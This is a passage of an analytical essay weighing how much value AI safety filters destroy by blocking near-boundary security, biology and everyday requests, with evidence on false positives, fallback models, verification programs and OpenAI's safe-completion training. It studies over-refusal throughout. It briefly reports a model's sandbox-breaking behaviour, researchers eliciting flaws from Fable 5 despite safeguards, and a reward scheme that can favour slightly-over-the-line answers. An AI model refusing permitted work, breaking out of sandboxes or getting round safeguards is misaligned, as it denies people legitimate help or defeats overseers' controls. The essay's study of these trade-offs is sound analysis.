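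Cisco and Aisle both have a commercial interest, because they sell security products and services, and Aisle's work depends on AI that can find flaws. Joseph Perla also has one, because his company routes requests between competing models and benefits when customers want alternatives. He said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These interests don't make the three wrong, and people outside the trade would hardly notice the problem, but none of them quantifies the loss.

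### What the less restricted models found

If help near the boundary is especially valuable, its benefits should be visible in the work of those who had it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, so they could secure widely used software before attackers had an equally capable model. The company later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

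Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported more than 271 vulnerabilities found with the preview model, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of bug hunting left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Grinstead has worked closely with Anthropic all year, so he is well informed but not neutral.

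These results are valuable in absolute terms, but the value lost to restriction depends on how many of the same flaws a less restricted or weaker model would have found. The three pieces of evidence on this all come through Anthropic.

The largest test used 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5, a less specialized model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, or about nine for every ten that Mythos 5.2 found. It also beat Mythos 5.1, which found 78.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly on par on its other evaluations. Published flaws may be an easy test, however, because people have already found them all.

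An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed new bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model the firm tried. At least one of those models found each of the rest, but a defender with only one of them would presumably have missed more than a sixth.

The third piece of evidence is an incident from June 2026, when researchers at Amazon reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its product and had a strong incentive to look for this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

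These figures suggest that the best substitute finds roughly 80% to 90% as many flaws as the most capable model. Claim C, that giving up near-boundary acts loses much of the value, therefore looks weak for this kind of work. But a count may mislead in either direction. The flaws that only Mythos can find are presumably subtle, and some may be very serious. However, most attackers can't find them yet either, so they are less urgent to repair than flaws that any criminal could find now with a free model. They will become more urgent as comparable models spread, which is why Glasswing gave defenders a head start.

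Finding more flaws also helps only if somebody repairs them. Anthropic used a Claude model from before Mythos to look for unknown flaws in open-source software. Its researchers checked each of the first findings by hand and wrote the repairs themselves, but as the number of findings grew, the company had to bring in outside help. Baloo says that volunteers who maintain such software are overwhelmed with AI-generated reports, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing them. When repairs can't keep up, finding the hundredth flaw is worth much less than finding the first, so access to a model that can find it is worth much less too.

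There is no comparable evidence for exploits and penetration tests. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, another of Anthropic's security tests, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but these tests were also run without safeguards. A member of the public who asks for an exploit can't use either model without safeguards. She can use an open-weight model or write the exploit herself, and how much she loses by doing so depends on her skill.

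### Fewer blocks from one version to the next

Anthropic soon replaced Fable 5's security filters with ones that it says produce fewer false positives. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the model released on 1 September 2026, reports 60% fewer false positives than with Fable 5. It also reports about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which is a different measure because some interventions may be justified.

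The improvement also reflects both more precise filters and a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the filters still redirect requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs. Suppose the old filters blocked 100 requests and the new ones block 40 of them. If 30 of the 60 newly answered requests were searches for vulnerabilities that the new rule permits, better filtering accounts for the other 30, or 43% of the 70 requests that the rule change didn't affect. Anthropic does not give the actual split.

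Anthropic's choice of what to release first makes sense because, among the uses near the edge of what is permitted, it offered others the most benefit relative to the risk. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government and most of the security community share this view. An exploit adds less for a defender who already knows what to repair, and it saves an attacker a difficult step.

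Fable 5.2 brought another reduction on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security reports that early testing showed about 60% fewer security blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. This figure covers three products and the earlier one is for Claude Code, so they probably don't measure the same thing. If they did, 16 of every 100 blocks that Fable 5 produced would remain (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Still, a large part of the original loss was evidently temporary. Anthropic could move closer to the limit once its instruments improved, like the operator of the chemical plant with better control. Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked in Fable 5.2.

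### Letting the filter see the contract

The consultant from the beginning of this section needs a way to prove who she is. Her request is identical to a criminal's, so a more precise filter can't help her. Students in the competition could only assert that they had permission, which a liar could do just as easily. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

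| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

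Some acts, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level. Anthropic also warns approved users that the filters will sometimes block work their level allows.

Verification gives the judge the missing fact without changing the act itself. The consultant's request becomes a clear case, and the margin no longer has to include her. The remaining burden falls on people who can't produce the required documents. A freelance penetration tester can get Defense access but can't apply for help with exploits. A small testing firm without one of the recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A company that wants to let its customers query the model directly can't yet get approval. Baloo's worry about small organizations is therefore partly right, although the lowest level is open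 to anyone with a paid plan who passes an identity check.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra model refuses advanced security requests, but vetted users can apply to a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's program and then applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar.

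An AI company can also deliver the benefit without giving anyone direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scanning product, Claude Security, that runs Mythos in the background. Business customers point it at their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask it for an exploit. They don't need verification to use it. For a firm that only wants its software repaired, this replaces most of the near-boundary help, so the firm loses little to the filters. It doesn't help penetration testers, whose clients pay them to prove that a break-in is possible.

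### One missed attack against many false positives

The case for a wide margin starts with the difference in stakes. When a harmless request is flagged, the programmer usually loses a few minutes and gets a slightly worse answer from the fallback model, whereas a harmful request that gets through could help someone shut down a hospital. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers used Cursor, an AI programming agent, to attack seven companies.

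Let *p* be the share of requests in the margin that are harmful, *H* the expected harm from answering one of those, and *c* the overall value lost by blocking a harmless one, after the fallback has done what it can. The margin is worth having if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *H* is $1 million and *c* is $20, blocking is worthwhile when more than about one request in 50,000 is harmful. Anthropic could then be right to block thousands of innocent people for each attacker it stops.

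The result depends heavily on both numbers. *H* counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it shrinks if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If an open-weight model would have helped him nearly as much and *H* is only $10,000, the threshold rises to one in 500. This is Bianco and Baloo's strongest point. It applies to most routine requests but not to abilities that no other model has, which is why Anthropic's rule on finding flaws singles out those abilities.

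*c* can also be much larger than the user's inconvenience. If *H* is again $1 million, and one in every 1,000 blocked requests would have led to a repair that prevented $1 million in damage, *c* rises from $20 to $1,020 and the threshold rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 1,000. A complete argument counts both defenders' rare, very valuable requests and attackers' rare, very harmful ones. Nobody has published good estimates of *p*, *H* or *c* for Fable 5.

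Baloo herself says that restrictions can slow the spread of sophisticated attacks and give defenders time. Government hackers already have the skills, she says, but a capable model lets many more people do sophisticated damage. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly told SC Media that the safeguards are speed bumps, which delay attackers but don't stop the most determined. The delay is very useful if defenders spend it making repairs, which was the aim of Glasswing.

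The filters seem to work on the requests they target. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox, while Fable 5 never did. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner found no harmful request about planning attacks or writing exploits that Fable 5 would carry out in a single turn. The margin of blocked harmless requests adds further protection, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only those requests.

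A wide margin may also have been necessary to release the model at all. Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously so that it could launch sooner, and says it accepted the false positives to make the model's other abilities widely available. If the realistic alternative in June was no public Fable 5, the margin left the public no worse off, even though it blocked many harmless requests.

Anthropic's incentives probably push it towards more caution than overall value would justify. After the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check nationalities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says weaker models could find the flaws in the report. If so, the failure gave attackers almost nothing new, yet Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. It then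 trained another classifier to block the reported behaviour, and it acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

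## Help with biology

Fable 5's biology filter was even broader than its security filter. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, the filter blocked almost every question about biology, including questions about blood tests and schoolwork. Two months later, it let most everyday questions through but still blocked professional research. Comparing the filter before and after this change makes it possible to separate what the safety margin blocked from what the rule itself forbade.

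### The filter at launch and in August

Outside testers ran into the filter immediately. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Users still got an answer from the fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and the newer Opus 5 by August. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores. One included the fallback's answers, which is a fairer measure for someone who wanted to know about a rash. The other counted every refusal as a failure, which is fairer for a scientist who needed the stronger model.

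Researchers were angry, partly because Anthropic had planned to make some of the switches without telling the user. It dropped that plan after the protests, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that the model would turn away people working on cancer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the blocking a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. This can waste earlier work, so a count of blocked questions probably understates the disruption.

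Anthropic had expected this. As in security, it accepted false positives to launch sooner, and it says waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Anthropic narrowed the filter on 7 August. The classifier learns from a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, for what to block and what to allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Staff then used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

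In security, some of the fall in false positives came from a decision to permit more kinds of work. In biology the rule did not change and only the margin shrank, so the 85% directly estimates how much the margin had been blocking. Of every 100 biology requests that Fable 5 had passed to a weaker model, Anthropic saw no reason to forbid about 85. The other 15 include virology, toxicology and molecular design, and some harmless questions that the remaining margin still blocks. The true share of research is probably higher than 15%, because a virologist who was turned away in June had little reason to try again in July.

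Everyday biology questions were always well within what is permitted. A question about what a high potassium reading means would have to become a very different question before a judge would forbid it. The enormous stakes in biology don't justify blocking it either, because explaining potassium doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Blocking such questions made sense only while the classifier couldn't reliably tell them from dangerous ones.

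Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, cut biology blocks by about another 40% from Fable 5.1's level. If Fable 5.1 blocked as much biology as the revised Fable 5, about nine of the original 100 fallbacks would remain (15 × 0.6). These still include most biology research.

### Where medicines and poisons overlap

Anthropic uses two examples to explain why it blocks ordinary-looking research. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. To make a live vaccine, a laboratory has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. A drug company and a poisoner would both need to ask how to purify a toxin. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous work as research. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment,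 which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

Gene therapy has the same difficulty. Doctors use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and the people who design these viruses need to know how a genetic change will affect the way the outer shell assembles. Anthropic tested AI models on this problem with material from Dyno Therapeutics. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic called the results promising for gene therapy and warned that the same ability could let people design dangerous viruses.

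These requests are near the boundary by every non-numerical measure. A different purpose alone would make them forbidden, and a fair number of expert judges might forbid them as they stand. The August revision could therefore help with these requests as little as a more precise security filter can help a penetration tester.

Reading the content more closely may not help much either. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters, output screening and content-based refusals are fundamentally unsuited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein or organism will do. An engineer can check that an exploit works by running it on a test machine, but a reviewer looking at a new protein sequence may have no way of telling whether it is a medicine, a poison or neither, even if its designer is honest.

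### What the blocked research is worth

Anthropic believes that biology and medicine are AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the opportunity is the biggest "by far", in a story Business Standard ran as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The company has an interest in this view, since it now runs its own drug programs. More importantly, the statement is about the whole field, which includes patients' questions about symptoms and doctors' questions about treatment, many of which the August revision allowed again.

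If 15 of every 100 original fallbacks were research requests and the other 85 were everyday ones, the blocked research requests would account for more than half of the value when each was worth more than about 5.7 times as much as an everyday request (85 ÷ 15). That is easy to believe of an answer that saves a laboratory a week of work. Claim B, that near-boundary acts hold more of the value than their number suggests, is therefore plausible for biology. Claim C, that giving them up means losing a lot of value, depends on how well the fallback does the same research.

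The best evidence is in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many modern medicines work by binding to a target in this way, although minibinders themselves are not a standard type of drug. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months for each target. The models used existing design software and received no scientific guidance after the initial prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Protein design campaigns today typically have a success rate of 10% to 15%.

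The two models were Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, and Opus 4.8, the fallback at Fable 5's launch. When each worked on 13 targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. A scientist who ordered 30 designs for one target would on average get eight binders from Mythos Preview and seven from Opus 4.8. With about 390 designs from each model, the difference could easily be chance. Of the two, only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks.

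Later models allow two more comparisons, both from Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2.

| Test | Mythos model | Opus model | Opus score as a share of the Mythos score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binders, 13 targets at once | 26.7% (Mythos Preview) | 22.6% (Opus 4.8) | 85% |
| Protein binders, 24-hour test | 85.1% (Mythos 5.2) | 82.6% (Opus 5.5, safeguards off) | 97% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research | 75.3% (Mythos 5.2) | 58.7% (Opus 5.5) | 78% |

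These shares probably overstate how well the fallback model serves a blocked user. Fable 5.2 still sends biology requests to Opus 5, not to Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Opus models also have some biology safeguards of their own, which Anthropic relaxes for scientists it has verified. If Opus also blocks a request, Anthropic offers no further fallback.

Fable 5.2 with its filters on scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, less than a point below Mythos 5.2. The filters evidently interfered with few of those tasks, so a good deal of scientific work is far from the edge of what is permitted. A virologist's usual work is quite different from the tasks in that benchmark, and the filters would probably interfere with more of it.

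Some scientists were limited more by the cost of computing than by the filter. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time with up to two and a half times as much computing for each, a bigger gain than came from choosing Mythos Preview over Opus 4.8. But the computing cost up to $10,000 per target, which Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says is more than the vast majority of protein designers have. A laboratory that can't afford the computing loses little when it also can't use the best model. Anthropic has since used an internal model to make more than 30 open-source biology programs about four times faster on average, and it is giving away the code, so scientists without access to the restricted models can get some of the benefit.

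If protein designers can get 85% of the results from the fallback, Opus 5, the filter does little harm to honest users, but it also does less to stop dishonest ones, who get Opus 5 too. Anthropic says that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much, and that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities available nowhere else. The filter can hinder weapons work without much harm to drug design only if weapons work depends more on the best model. That may be true, because a drug designer can order 30 proteins and keep the one that works, while an attacker following a long procedure may need every step to be right. The protein experiments didn't test whether weapons work depends more on the best model.

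Much of the work of making a drug is also far from the boundary. Anthropic gave Opus 5, which anyone can use, the raw instrument files for a chemical sample, and it returned an analysis in under 25 minutes. It estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. At the biotechnology company Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven more. The check took under three hours of human time instead of more than 25, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. Anthropic holds that obstacles to faster drug development occur throughout the process, which counts against the idea that most of the value is in molecular design.

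Molecular design, however, has produced more striking results. Six scientists at Generate Biomedicines used Claude Code to shorten one component of a cancer therapy by about 70%, and the modified immune cells produced roughly ten times as many cancer-detecting receptors. Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for a possible food-allergy treatment. Three appeared to beat the standard medicine in a laboratory test. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* notes that most of this work has not reached human trials. The results also don't show how much less these teams would have achieved with a weaker model.

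The evidence from Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic bought in July, is weaker than it looks. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories in a search for treatments for rare muscular dystrophies. Seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned the treatment by litter instead of at random, and tested the treated mice at least four months after the others. The colony was moved in between. The team also reviewed six mistakes by Claude, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent.

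All of these results come from Anthropic or its partners, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Because OpenAI gains nothing by criticizing its own product, this is some corroboration that the loss exists, though it doesn't show how large the loss is.

### A trial with beginners

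A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, found much less impressive results for AI in the laboratory. Its 153 participants were all novices, and the AI models dated from mid-2025. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages are four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two nearly equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled a small chance of success. The task was also so hard that almost everyone failed, and the completion rate doesn't show whether AI helped with the earlier steps.

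If AI adds little to what beginners can do in the lab, then blocking its help does little to hold back honest beginners or to prevent harm by dishonest ones.

It is unclear whether this still holds for the models of 2026. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and it concluded from its own assessments that the model could give an attacker significant help. Business Standard reports that the company also found cases in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons, a claim that some people doubted. Better advice would probably help beginners more, but it might change little if they failed because they couldn't handle cells and pipettes well enough. Only a new trial could show how much it would help.

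The trial is even weaker evidence about experts, who already have the skills that novices lack. In the protein experiment, professional laboratories did the physical work, and the models' designs became working binders at about twice the usual rate. Experts lose the most from the block on research, but they also staff state weapons programs, which are among the users Anthropic is most worried about. A finding that AI is nearly useless to amateurs would therefore be a poor reason to change professionals' access in either direction.

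### Access for verified scientists

Anthropic's answer is to check scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled, while other researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus-class models. In early September, R&D World described the program as open by invitation to selected US organizations. By November, organizations could apply, and Mythos 5.2 was available to those that passed vetting.

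Some professionals now have access to the virology and molecular design that Fable blocks for everybody, though it is hard to say how many. The main public signs of uptake are that a first group has enrolled and applications have opened, but neither shows what share of working biologists has access or how long the others wait.

An identity check also gives less assurance in biology than in security. A penetration tester's contract lists the systems she may attack and usually the dates, whereas a virologist's university post shows only who employs her, and her employer can't know what she will do with a method once she has learned it. Feldman and colleagues propose a system modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, in which research institutions vouch for users and monitoring continues after they get access, just as banks keep monitoring accounts after opening them.

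Anthropic already does some of this. By default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A drug company may dislike leaving data on its unpatented molecules on another company's servers for a month, and Anthropic is preparing a version in which the monitoring runs on data held in the customer's own systems. Until that version is ready, customers have to give up some secrecy to get access.

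OpenAI restricts its program to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Large drug companies and universities can meet these conditions easily. A company like Mithril, with one employee and eleven contractors' laboratories, would find it harder, though it may need the AI more because it has no staff of specialists.

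## Everyday requests to AI assistants

Virologists and penetration testers are a tiny minority of the people who use AI assistants. Far more people want a recipe, a better cover letter or help with a tax form. If most of the value comes from requests like these, a safety margin can make an assistant much less useful to a few specialists while reducing its total value only slightly.

### What people ask for

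Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. An AI model sorted one message from each conversation by topic, so no researcher had to read the messages. These were the main topics by the end of the period.

| Topic | Share of messages | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, a training plan |
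| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, translating, drafting an email |
| Images and other media | 7% | Making or analysing a picture |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculations |

Only 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 related to paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. Most of the writing requests were modest, since two thirds were for changes to text the user already had.

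The topics on this list don't show how close a request is to the boundary, though nearly all of them look far from it. How-to advice includes questions about opening a locked door, and health advice includes questions about the highest safe dose of a drug. Chatterji and colleagues didn't sort messages by risk. They also left out banned accounts and deleted conversations, which probably contain more than their share of forbidden and near-boundary requests, and business subscriptions, whose users include many of the professionals who would make legitimate near-boundary requests.

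Anthropic (2026) found a similar mixture in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. This time the classifier sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In the chat product and Cowork, which handles longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% personal guidance. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and on the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These shares exclude Claude Code, where people mostly write software and where the security filters are more likely to interfere.

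### How often the filters step in

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share is probably lower now, since the company has narrowed its security and biology filters.

The 5% figure is a poor estimate of how much use is near the boundary. It includes false positives, which turned out to be the great majority in biology, and it misses requests outside the few dangerous fields the filters cover. For example, someone who asks for a ruthless negotiating plan or a fierce political speech may be close to breaking a law or a moral rule without setting off any filter.

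The figure also leaves out people who, like the virologist turned away in June, have stopped asking. If five such people stay away for every five sessions blocked out of 100, filters prevent ten of the 105 sessions that people wanted, or 9.5%.

### What a blocked session is worth

Suppose that 5% of sessions set off a filter and that each of these is worth *k* times as much to the user as an ordinary session. Their share of the total value is

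5*k* ÷ (5*k* + 95).

| Value compared with an ordinary session (*k*) | Share of all value | Loss if the fallback delivers 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 21% | 3.1% |
| 19 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 84% | 12.6% |

The 85% figure for the fallback comes from the protein experiment described earlier. For a penetration tester who needs an exploit, the fallback is almost useless, and the loss is close to the figure in the middle column.

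The 5% of sessions that are blocked would account for half of the total value if each were worth 19 ordinary sessions, which is plausible for laboratory research. But many blocked sessions are everyday requests. If 85% of them were, as in biology, only 0.75% of all sessions would be near the boundary, and each would have to be worth about 132 ordinary sessions to account for half of the value.

AI companies have only begun to collect the data needed to tell whether near-boundary sessions are worth that much more. Anthropic's closest measure is the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, in each work-related conversation. Tokens cost money to process, and their number tends to rise with the wage of the occupation that normally does the task. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5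 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. If value were proportional to tokens, building one app would be worth at least fifteen explanations.

Weighting by tokens would therefore move a good deal of the value from explanations to software. Most software is far from the boundary too, so this adds little support for the claim, though it gives more weight to the work that security filters interrupt. Token counts also poorly reflect the value of short, important questions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together needs one correct sentence, which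 may be worth more than a long report.

A study also found that scientists' most common use of AI isn't the work they consider most important. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But the scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. They may use Claude for analysis because it is good at it, or because analysis takes so much of their time.

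A better measure would be the time each answer saves. In January, Anthropic (2026) began recording how complex tasks are and how often Claude succeeds at them, which are two of the inputs needed to estimate that time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison between the requests their filters block and those they let through.

Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave users in the United States at least $97 billion in benefit in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate is based on choice experiments that measured how much people would pay for generative AI. Near-boundary help would have had to provide more than $48 billion of that benefit to account for half, which seems unlikely given what consumers asked for. But a consumer's willingness to pay leaves out most of the benefit that others get from a repaired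 browser or a new medicine.

The estimate has the great advantage of allowing for substitutes. Chatterji and colleagues note that seeking information through ChatGPT is very similar to searching the web. If a search would have given a user 90% of what she wanted, ChatGPT added only the last 10%. Critics of safety margins could fairly point out that a fallback model reduces the loss from blocked requests, just as a search engine reduces the value added by answering ordinary ones. Subtracting the substitute for only one of these two kinds of request would bias the comparison in favour of the other.

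### A filter that touches very few sessions

Fable 5 also filters requests for help with building frontier models, the most capable AI systems. This filter affects a much smaller share of sessions than the 5%, because very few people build such systems. Counting sessions is especially misleading here, since the few customers affected may be willing to pay enormous sums.

Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports figures from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. In April 2026, the value of staff's Claude usage, at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel (excluding pay in shares) for the first time. By September, the value of that usage was more than 250 times what it had been in January, and Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to the company's code.

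These figures overstate what a competitor would lose to the filter. Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own product, so its staff may use Claude for things they would never buy at that price. Much of their work is also ordinary programming, which a competitor could do with Claude or a rival model without coming close to what the filter blocks. Still, the filter could cost a few firms a lot of money, even though almost no users encounter it.

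The loss in overall value is much harder to judge. Anthropic told investors that using AI to build the next generation of models could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress. If that risk is large, help with building frontier models may be very valuable to the firm that gets it but do more harm than good overall. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such help from competitors while using it freely itself.

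### Judging the answer instead of the request

Answers, like requests, can be near the boundary or far from it. An assistant asked how car thieves work could describe common methods or give instructions for stealing a particular model. Blocking the question prevents both answers, although only the instructions would do much to help a thief.

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way to train models to take advantage of this. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compare it with the older method, refusal training, which teaches a model to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the request. They twice asked OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the more technically worded request and refused the blunter one. Because the information requested was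 the same, at least one decision was wrong.

With safe-completion training, a model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises, and other AI systems score each of its answers from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores:

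reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A careful overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

However, multiplying helpfulness by safety can still reward a minor policy violation, because the safety score falls gradually and gives such a violation an intermediate value. If a little more detail raises helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers safety from 1 to 0.8, the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Unless the safety score fell more steeply, training would then favour an answer slightly over the line, which is a milder form of the old worry that optimizers push towards the edge of what is permitted.

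OpenAI changed its policy on help with wrongdoing at the same time. Under the old policy, models were supposed to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for instructions. Now they should consider whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so they may give a general account of how car thieves work. If a user says outright that he wants to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information alone would be acceptable.

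Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. An AI grader judged answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, to be safe more often than answers from o3. The difference was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3, they trained two smaller models meant to differ only in their safety training. The one with safe-completion training was again safer on dual-use prompts, and slightly more helpful.

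Human reviewers then compared both pairs on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: safe answers | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: safe answers | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

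(Reviewers called the remaining comparisons of helpfulness a tie.)

These results suggest that a developer can often give more help without accepting more risk. But the AI grader's helpfulness scores leave out part of the loss, because they are averages over safe answers only. o3's full answer would have given a licensed firework engineer exactly what he needed, but o3's average excludes such an answer if it is judged unsafe. GPT-5 declined to give him the numbers and instead offered a checklist of questions for his supplier and a circuit calculation with the values left blank. That is better than a refusal, but he still has to find the numbers elsewhere. The human reviewers did compare all the answers, but they did not need the information themselves.

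Safe completions also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the earlier calculation for security filters, this lowers *H*, the expected harm from answering a harmful request, which weakens the case for a wide margin around the rule.

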